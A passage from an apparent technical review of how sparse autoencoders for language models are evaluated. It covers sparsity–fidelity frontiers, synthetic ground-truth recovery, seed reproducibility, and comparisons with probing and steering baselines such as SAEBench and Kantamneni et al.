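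Matching SAEs on one quantity that isn't plotted can create a mismatch on another. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a parameter-saving design with ordinary SAEs, giving the ordinary SAEs fewer latents so that both have the same number of learned parameters. This is fair to someone limited by memory, but someone who wants to know which design makes better use of 4,096 latents needs a different comparison.

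Extra training is easy to overlook when a new method builds on an old one. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) took a finished SAE, replaced its activation function with an adjustable one, and continued training at the same L0, so their version got more training than the original. As a control, they froze the new function during the extra training and found that most of the improvement over ReLU SAEs came from the function itself. Deshpande trained paired SAEs on the same tokens, but the added term made each training step take 21% longer, not counting the time to run GPT-2.

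Plotting every hidden axis would make it rarer for one method to dominate another. A researcher can instead hold such a quantity fixed or draw a separate curve for each of its values, as Lieberum and colleagues did for dictionary size.

### Tests for a good axis

#### Trivial solutions

A method should not be able to score well on an axis by doing something useless. L0 and error fail this test as a pair, as the dictionary with one latent per activation shows. A more practical check is to handicap an SAE and see how far its score falls. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes either the encoder or the dictionary directions at random values and trains the rest of the SAE. These SAEs were only modestly worse than fully trained ones on prediction loss and KL divergence. A third version, whose directions could move slightly from their random starting points, roughly matched fully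 trained ReLU SAEs. So a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) use a simplified model to explain why the usual two axes can favour mixed latents. The model represents each concept as a unit vector perpendicular to the others. If every latent stands for a single concept, each concept present adds either one active latent or one unit of squared error, so L0 plus squared error equals the average number of concepts present. A latent that combines two concepts that often occur together can lower this sum, because it accounts for both with one active latent instead of two.

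They therefore add a third axis for how mixed the latents are. They prove that requiring purer latents can never lower the L0 needed for a given error. This holds for any extra requirement, because ruling out some SAEs cannot improve the best one. How much L0 rises is therefore more informative than whether it rises. They also derive conditions that a valid score for mixing should meet, and test existing scores against them on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None of the widely used scores clearly passed. Automated interpretability, in which a language model describes each latent and then predicts where it activates, did worse than scores that need much less compute.

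#### Restatements

A second axis should add information. Plotting both squared error and FVU for one layer adds nothing, and a total score that includes both counts reconstruction twice. Two axes that measure the same quality with independent noise can also do harm, because two almost equal SAEs may each score better on one axis, so that neither dominates the other.

Two scores can be correlated simply because both depend on sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their metrics were strongly correlated with L0, a measure of sparsity, and recommend comparing methods at several sparsity levels. To check whether sparsity explains a correlation, one can compare SAEs trained with different methods at the same L0 and see whether the two scores still rank them alike.

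#### Units

Finally, a user should be able to say what one unit of an axis is worth. Otherwise, it is hard to choose the smallest gap that matters or to decide between a linear and a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can change the hypervolume ranking.

The rise in loss is easy to interpret because loss can be converted to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.7 increases perplexity from 12.2 to 14.9. Loss recovered has no similar interpretation. If the original loss is 2.5 and the baseline loss is 10, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.75 more than doubles the perplexity but still scores 0.90.

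L0 is easy to interpret for someone who reads every active latent, because each one adds a label to read. Bits make sense for storing or sending activations, but are harder to relate to a reader's effort. A larger dictionary doesn't make each label slower to read, but labeling a million entries takes about 64 times as much work as labeling 16,000.

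## Does a better frontier mean that the right features were found?

Gao and colleagues show that a better frontier is not always an improvement, using the example of the unlimited dictionary, which has a separate latent for every activation. But no real SAE comes close to that limit. If GPT-2's activations pointed equally often in every direction of their 768-dimensional space, reaching an FVU of 0.1 with one active latent would take more than 10³⁸⁰ latents. The practical question is whether SAEs of ordinary size also improve their frontier by learning the wrong directions.

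To check whether an SAE found the right features, researchers need to know the true directions, and nobody knows them for a language model. Researchers therefore make synthetic activations. They choose a set of directions (the ground-truth features), decide how often each one is present, and add up the features present to get an activation. They can then train an SAE on these activations and compare its dictionary with the true directions.

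### Why a wrong dictionary can reconstruct better

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 mutually perpendicular features in 100-dimensional activations. The features had random correlations, and an average of 11 were present at a time, which the paper calls the true L0. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

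The SAE with an L0 of 5 still reconstructed the activations better than the correct dictionary did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a second SAE from the true features, also limited to five active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The correct dictionary had the larger error whenever L0 was below 11, so in that range a researcher relying on a sparsity–fidelity plot would reject a training method that found exactly the right features.

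A case with two features shows why. Let A be the direction (1, 0) and B the direction (0, 1). A is present alone on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither on the remaining 20%. The true L0 is 1.2, but the SAE may use only one latent per token. The correct dictionary contains A and B. A mixed dictionary replaces A with (0.83, 0.55), which points mostly along A and partly along B.

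| Features present | Share of tokens | Error, correct dictionary | Error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

When both features are present, the correct dictionary has to leave one out. The mixed latent captures most of both, with a small error when A is alone. An even better dictionary for this example has one latent for "A alone", (1, 0), and one for "A with B", (0.71, 0.71). It reconstructs everything perfectly, but B has no latent of its own.

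Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a result for TopK SAEs that have no offsets and use the same directions in the encoder and decoder. For any number of perpendicular features, if some tokens have more features present than the SAE may have active latents, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the average squared error. They prove this by tilting the latent for one feature, A, slightly towards another, B, by ε. When both features are present but only A's latent is active, the error falls in proportion to ε. When A is present without B, the error rises only in proportion to ε². With feature strengths of 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 in the first case and rises from 0 to 0.01 in the second. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, so gradient-based training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

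They observed this drift in an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2. The SAE started from the correct dictionary with its L0 set to 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four absorbed some of it. When the correlation was negative, those latents absorbed a negative amount of it, and without correlation they didn't mix in any of it. Negative mixing could be common in language models because most concepts rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature.

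The theorem does not explain all of these results. The paper applies it to negative mixing too, but in the proof the benefit of a tilt depends on the product of two strengths, which are always positive. The theorem therefore implies positive mixing whenever two features compete for a place, even if they are uncorrelated. The mismatch probably arises because the SAEs in the experiment added a constant vector to every reconstruction, and the theorem does not include this vector. The vector can supply the average amount of whatever the SAE omits, so tilting a latent helps only by capturing departures from that average, and these depend on correlations.

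### Estimating the right L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it from the dictionary. Their score is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If two otherwise perpendicular latents each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0, so mixing one common feature into many latents raises the score. In the experiment with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

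They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The score had a clear minimum on Llama. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, fell steeply, and then stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0. In both models the steep part ended near an L0 of 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, probes that used only a few latents also detected concepts best near that L0. For layer 12 of Gemma, the paper puts the correct L0 at about 200 to 250, while most of the public SAEs it surveyed had an L0 below 100. The range of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend would also be too low for that layer.

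This is reasonable evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but it is indirect because the probing tasks stand in for features that nobody can check. A dictionary of random directions would also get a low score, so the test can only compare SAEs trained in the same way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the test mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low.

There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents appeared purer than at 200 while others appeared more mixed, which suggests that the setting was too low for some latents and too high for others. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. With only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, the score was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features that were present, and some mixing remained there.

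When the right L0 is unknown, it is safer to start training with a high L0 than a low one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE still learned the correct features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

### How to measure recovery

The simplest measure of recovery finds the most similar latent for each ground-truth feature and counts the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.9. Under this rule, two features can claim the same latent, and a latent can point the right way but be active at the wrong times. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use three scores that cover these cases:

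- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute similarity of the pairs.
- Uniqueness finds the closest feature for every latent, counts how many different features appear, and divides by the number of latents.
- F1 compares when a latent is active with when its closest feature is present. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

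Chanin also uses versions of MCC and F1 to check whether benchmark scores for SAEs follow the ground truth.

### Equal reconstruction, unequal recovery

An SAE with the correct L0 can still miss most features when they far outnumber the dimensions of the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* put 3,200 features into 100-dimensional activations, with an average of 20 present at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types of SAE tested had an FVU of about 0.29. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

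The contrast was even greater when all features were equally frequent. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none, despite an FVU of about 0.33. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. The paper suggests that TopK's fixed limit on every token leaves less room for alternative solutions, but it does not test this explanation.

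The features in *SynthSAEBench* have more of the structure one might expect in language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A few of the features are frequent, many are rare, and the correlations between them are weak. About two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be present only if its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The true L0 is 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds per value. They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

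Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed poorly, a combination they also show on language models. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution from the activation before choosing the next. For most SAE types, results varied too little between seeds to see on the plots, so chance does not explain the difference between these two.

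A further experiment suggests how Matching Pursuit gets its low error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other types reconstructed worse. Matching Pursuit reconstructed better, but its MCC and F1 fell. This may be partly because 25 directions, each chosen to fit what the previous ones left over, can cover more of a 256-dimensional vector than of a 1,536-dimensional one, whether or not they match the features that produced it.

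No SAE in the benchmark recovered the features well enough to replace supervised detection. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect those features.

Matryoshka SAEs were best in *SynthSAEBench* but among the worst in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Differences between the two tests' synthetic data probably explain much of this. Matryoshka training emphasizes general concepts, which should help when features form hierarchies, but the 3,200 features in *Sanity Checks* were independent and so had no hierarchy.

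### Cases where reconstruction and recovery improve together

A better frontier sometimes comes with better recovery. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight numbers, and the network kept 22 of the features. Bal trained TopK and ReLU SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations, using three seeds per setting, and counted a feature as recovered if a latent had a similarity to it of at least 0.90.

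| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| ReLU, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| ReLU, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

At an L0 of about 4, TopK dominated ReLU and also recovered more features. At k = 9, TopK again dominated the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.01 and had less than a fifth of its error, but it recovered the same share of features. The low error means little here, because TopK uses nine active latents to reconstruct only eight numbers.

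The apparent collapse in recovery as k rises in the table is a fragile result. When Bal retrained the SAE with k = 13 using stricter control of numerical rounding, 18 of the 22 features passed the same threshold, or 82% instead of 11%. Bal notes that the stricter procedure led to different weights. With k = 4, all 22 features passed again.

The similarity score missed a fault even in that SAE. In two of its 22 matches, the latent had a similarity above 0.999 to its feature but was never active when that feature was present. The network had stored some pairs of features as opposite directions, and the SAE used one latent for each pair. Because a latent's strength can't be negative, it responded to only one of the two features. Absolute cosine similarity counts both as recovered, so evaluations also need to test when latents are active.

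*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports gains on several measures at once in real language models. Ordinary training lets a latent's encoder row and dictionary direction become misaligned. Aligned training fixes their dot product at 1, so an activation equal to the latent's dictionary direction gives that latent a score of 1 before any offset. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this lowered reconstruction error at matched L0. It also cut the share of latents that never activate from about 20% to almost zero in small ReLU SAEs, and made dictionaries trained with different seeds more similar.

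These results show that reconstruction can improve without reducing stability. Brzozowski and Chung did not test whether the SAEs recover known features, so the results do not establish that the latents are correct. In a test of removing an unwanted association, aligned SAEs did better than ordinary SAEs on Pythia at every sparsity level, but ordinary SAEs did slightly better on Gemma at an L0 of 110 or below.

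### Do separate training runs find the same latents?

Without ground truth, researchers can at least check whether two training runs agree. If a model has one correct set of features and SAEs find it, changing the random seed should not change the dictionary much.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings chose the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

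Many unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. So each run misses some concepts that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more reproducible than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, even though TopK usually has the better frontier.

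In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in other runs. They counted any latent with a similar decoder direction as a match, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. Frequently active latents reappeared more often, which helps explain why reconstruction can be stable while the dictionary is not.

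Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off stable latents, which reappear in at least 95% of runs, and unstable ones, which reappear in at most 5%. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents.

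An unstable latent may reflect real structure rather than noise. Suppose part of the activation varies within a plane. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the plane as well as (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) do, so SAEs trained with different seeds may learn different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, unstable latents from different runs lay in similar subspaces. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the latents spanned an effective 59% to 65% of all dimensions, and two subspaces that large would overlap a great deal anyway. In a synthetic test, SAEs recovered the subspace containing some known features without recovering the features individually.

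The amount of training data affects reconstruction and reproducibility differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the share of latents on Gemma-2-2B that matched the reference.

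| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

After 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference's, but fewer than half of the latents matched. A training curve that has levelled off is therefore poor evidence that the dictionary has stopped changing. The comparison with one reference does not show how many latents two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would share. If that number is also low, as Paulo and Belrose's results suggest it may be, training on more data will only partly reduce the mismatch.

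Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it end up with the same dictionary as the data grow. The conditions include that training gets close to the lowest possible loss and that all dictionaries with that loss contain the same latents. Even when these conditions hold, the shared dictionary can be wrong. In the example with features A and B, the dictionary with latents for "A alone" and "A with B" has zero error, so two successful runs could both produce it. Reproducibility is therefore a useful check on claims about individual latents, but it can't replace a test of what they represent.

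### What if features are not directions?

All the synthetic tests build activations by adding up fixed directions, but language models may not always do so. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that some concepts are arranged in circles, so that no single direction represents them. An SAE could cover such a circle with ten latents or with a hundred, and there would be no correct dictionary to compare it with. Critics can therefore argue that failures on synthetic data are weak evidence about real models.

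In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a "best-case scenario" because its activations are sums of directions, as SAEs assume. If an SAE fails there, the failure can't be due to features with a more complicated shape, and there is little reason to expect better results when the assumption is false.

The reply is convincing that a good frontier does not guarantee correct features, because one clear failure under favourable assumptions is enough to show this. But the benchmark is a best case only in the shape of its features. The paper estimates that these features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and nobody knows whether features in real models overlap that much. The SAEs also have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which by itself makes latents more likely to mix features. A real model could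 be easier in either respect.

The reply is less helpful for choosing a method. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns known from language models, such as the near tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which gives its rankings some credibility. Matryoshka SAEs also kept their lead in recovery under most changes to the benchmark. But when the strength of each feature varied widely, plain ReLU SAEs had the best MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge not knowing the right number of features, correlations or depth of hierarchy for a real model. Until someone can measure these, a researcher choosing between TopK and Matryoshka SAEs has to guess which synthetic data most resemble the model.

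## Does a better frontier predict usefulness on practical tasks?

Researchers can't compare an SAE for a language model with the model's true features, but they can test whether it helps with a task. If the frontier is a good proxy metric, SAEs that reconstruct activations better at a given L0 should also be better for detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour. Even then, the best SAE might do worse on these tasks than a much simpler method, and a comparison of only SAEs wouldn't show this.

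### Eight scores for the same SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to compare the frontier with other measures of quality. Its more than 200 SAEs come from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Six of the seven types are those already described, from ReLU to Matryoshka. The seventh, p-annealing, starts with the usual penalty on strengths and gradually makes it behave more like a count of active latents. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and every SAE saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. SAEBench then gives each SAE eight scores:

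- Loss recovered measures fidelity, with zeros as the baseline.
- Automated interpretability measures how readable the latents are. GPT-4o-mini writes the descriptions and makes the predictions, with 14 test passages per latent.
- Sparse probing measures how well a single latent detects a known concept, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. It covers 35 yes-or-no tasks.
- Absorption uses the first letters of words. It measures, for example, how far more specific latents have taken over from a latent for "starts with S".
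- RAVEL, the test of changing one fact about a city and no others, copies the values of some latents from one city to another.
- Unlearning suppresses latents linked to biology. It measures how many questions about dangerous biology the model then gets wrong, counting only settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has seen only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The test switches off 20 latents linked to gender and measures how much better the classifier then separates professors from nurses of both sexes.
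- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one class, such as dentists. It compares the damage to the probe for dentists with the damage to probes for other professions.

The score for spurious correlation removal is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. If switching off the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues describe some of the eight evaluations, including sparse probing and absorption, as diagnostic tests rather than practical tasks.

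### Where the rankings disagree

For the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the types ranked in this order by loss recovered at an L0 below 100: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Someone choosing a type by its frontier would therefore have picked BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth, but they were best on five of the eight scores: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Their advantage was clearest at an L0 between 40 and 200. On absorption and spurious correlation removal, they led by 30% to 40%.

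The frontier predicted which type of SAE would do worst better than it predicted which would do best. ReLU SAEs had the lowest fidelity and also did worst on absorption, RAVEL and both tests that switch latents off. But ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 were the best of all at sparse probing. In the middle of the ranking, Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealing SAEs but consistently had more absorption.

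Matryoshka's advantage was also limited, since Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others at an L0 above 200. RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation scores were highest above 400, so Matryoshka SAEs led these two tests mainly at L0 values where SAEs in general scored below their best. As with readability and reconstruction, no single L0 suited all the remaining scores. Absorption fell as L0 rose, while sparse probing and spurious correlation removal sometimes peaked at moderate values. A frontier shows how much fidelity improves with each extra active latent, but not which L0 a task needs.

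#### Larger dictionaries

Choosing the dictionary size by fidelity can also make other results worse. Increasing it from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every type of SAE. But absorption got worse for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most types also got worse at spurious correlation removal, although Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

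Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries split general concepts into narrower ones. A larger SAE can have a latent for "snake", so its "starts with S" latent no longer has to activate on that word. Matryoshka training works against this by keeping general concepts in the early latents.

The decline may have two less interesting explanations. Switching off 20 latents affects a smaller share of a larger dictionary, which could lower the score for spurious correlation removal. But the decline persisted for most types when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents switched off from 5 to 500. ReLU SAEs were an exception, improving between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though from the lowest scores of any type. The larger SAEs may also have been further from convergence, since all sizes were trained on the same number of tokens. This probably doesn't explain the whole decline,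 because in SAEs with 16,000 latents, most of the improvement in many scores came within the first 50 million tokens.

The public Gemma Scope SAEs, with dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents, showed the same pattern. The larger ones reconstructed activations better and had more readable latents, but they did worse on absorption and on both tests that switch latents off.

#### A smaller model

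Fidelity rankings were similar on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, but rankings on several other scores differed. In particular, Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage in spurious correlation removal on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model, which may represent professions, spelling and demographic groups too weakly for an SAE to isolate them. This is plausible, but comparing two models isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason. Because the results differed, the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes mostly from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and similar frontier rankings on two models are no evidence that their task rankings will be similar.

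### Do readable latents steer better?

To steer a model, for example to make it write about cake, people add a latent's direction to the model's activations. They usually pick the latent by its description, so SAEs with more readable latents might be better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five SAE types, six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820, and three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). Each SAE had about 16,000 latents.

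They measured readability with SAEBench's automated interpretability score. To measure steering, they took 100 latents from each SAE and amplified them one at a time while the model responded to ordinary instructions. A language model judged whether each response contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. They used half of the instructions to choose how strongly to amplify each latent and the other half for scoring.

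#### Reading a rank correlation

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which checks every pair of SAEs. A pair agrees if the more readable SAE also steers better. Ignoring ties, the formula is:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The value is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when pairs agree as often as they disagree. The share of agreeing pairs is (1 + τ)/2.

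Two rankings can be fairly highly correlated and still disagree about which type is best. Suppose the ranking of the seven SAEBench types on a task matched their ranking by loss recovered, except that Matryoshka moved from fifth place to first. Four of the 21 pairs would disagree, so τ would be (17 − 4)/21, or 0.62, but choosing the type with the highest loss recovered would still be the wrong choice for the task.

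#### What the 90 SAEs showed

Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.159 to 0.419. The more readable SAE of a pair therefore steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The association was positive within each language model but weaker on Gemma-2-2B (0.22) than on Qwen-2.5-3B (0.46).

Sparsity may explain part of the correlation, because L0 can affect both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar L0, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correlation also varied widely between L0 levels, with τ at 0.54 for an L0 near 50 and −0.22 for an L0 near 520. With only 15 SAEs at each level, unrelated rankings would give a τ between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95% of cases. The 0.54 is outside that range, but the −0.22 is well inside it, so it is weak evidence that readable latents steer worse.

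Even the value at 50 is hard to apply, because 75 of the 105 pairs at each level compare SAEs trained on different language models, while a user normally chooses between SAEs for the same model. If one model is easier both to describe and to steer, the interpretability and steering rankings will agree on these pairs whatever types of SAE they contain.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Steering with the selected latents scored 2.0 to 2.5 times as high as steering without selection. Some of this gain may be luck, because they tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

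According to the paper's summary, the correlation between readability and steering vanishes after this selection. But the reported τ of −0.07 is the correlation between readability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the steering score after selection. If every SAE improved by the same percentage, the order of their steering scores would stay the same, and so would the original correlation. The result therefore shows that readability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from selection, but not whether readable SAEs still steer better afterwards.

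Wang and colleagues correlated steering with readability, not with reconstruction error, so this evidence doesn't test the frontier directly. It does weaken one argument for the frontier, which is that sparse, accurate SAEs have readable latents and that readable latents are useful. Neither step always holds, and here the more readable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about two-thirds of the time.

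### Words with several meanings

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) challenge the frontier more directly in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and one about a gap between teeth. For each sentence, they found the latent most active on the shared word. A good SAE should have the same top latent when the meanings match and different ones when they don't.

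Ordinary ReLU SAEs had the best F1 score on this test, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although researchers developed JumpReLU and TopK to improve the frontier. Larger dictionaries, however, improved both the frontier and accuracy on word meanings, until accuracy levelled off when the dictionary size was about 64 times the number of neurons. So a better frontier predicted better results on this test when dictionary size changed, up to that point, but not when the type of SAE changed.

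The disagreement about types is only suggestive. Minegishi and colleagues trained these SAEs on one early layer of GPT-2 Small, and by default on sentences from the same dataset they tested on. Their TopK SAEs had 96 to 384 active latents per token, far more than most people would want to read. The test uses only the most active latent, which may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

F1 is also too high for an SAE that ignores meaning. If the same latent were always the most active on a given word, recall would be 1, precision 0.5 and F1 0.67, while accuracy would be only 50%. A type of SAE could therefore raise its F1 by merging meanings, so accuracy is a safer score here.

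### Probing compared with ordinary classifiers

All these comparisons are between SAEs. A frontier can rank TopK above ReLU, but it can't include methods that don't produce sparse reconstructions. Someone who wants to detect a concept could skip the SAE and train a classifier on the activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and public JumpReLU SAEs. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on the raw activations.

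Their measure was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner choosing among several methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, because picking the best SAE probe after seeing the test results would have overstated how well SAEs perform. They ran this procedure once with only the standard classifiers and once with SAE probes added. If SAEs are useful, adding them should raise the average test AUC.

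With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might protect a probe from fitting noise. They tried four:

- As few as two training examples.
- Classes of very unequal size, down to 5% of examples in one class.
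- Training data in which up to half of the labels had been flipped at random.
- Test examples that differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four settings, and they often did worse than logistic regression on changed test examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations. Its description would have seemed accurate to anyone who checked it only on English text.

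#### Why earlier results looked better

The choice of baseline explains much of the difference from more favourable reports. When SAE probes and standard classifiers both used only the last token of each text, the SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the standard classifiers were still restricted to the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that also used the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

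SAEBench uses an even weaker baseline for sparse probing. It compares the best single latent with the best single entry of the activation, which scores only 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B, and all the SAEs beat that easily. This is a fair test of whether latents isolate concepts better than neurons do, but someone who needs a detector has no reason to use only one entry.

#### Have newer types helped?

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, many of them meant to improve the frontier, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained. Newer designs had slightly better probing results, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread between SAEs. Higher L0 did improve results, so users who prefer very sparse SAEs for readability may lose some accuracy.

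*Shaped SAEs* (2026) found a similar gap between benchmarks. Its new type of SAE beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because some of the older SAEs had a slightly different L0. Still, a developer who had used only SAEBench would have expected a larger benefit.

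### Steering compared with prompting

Asking the model for the desired output is an even simpler alternative to steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the automatically written labels of public SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

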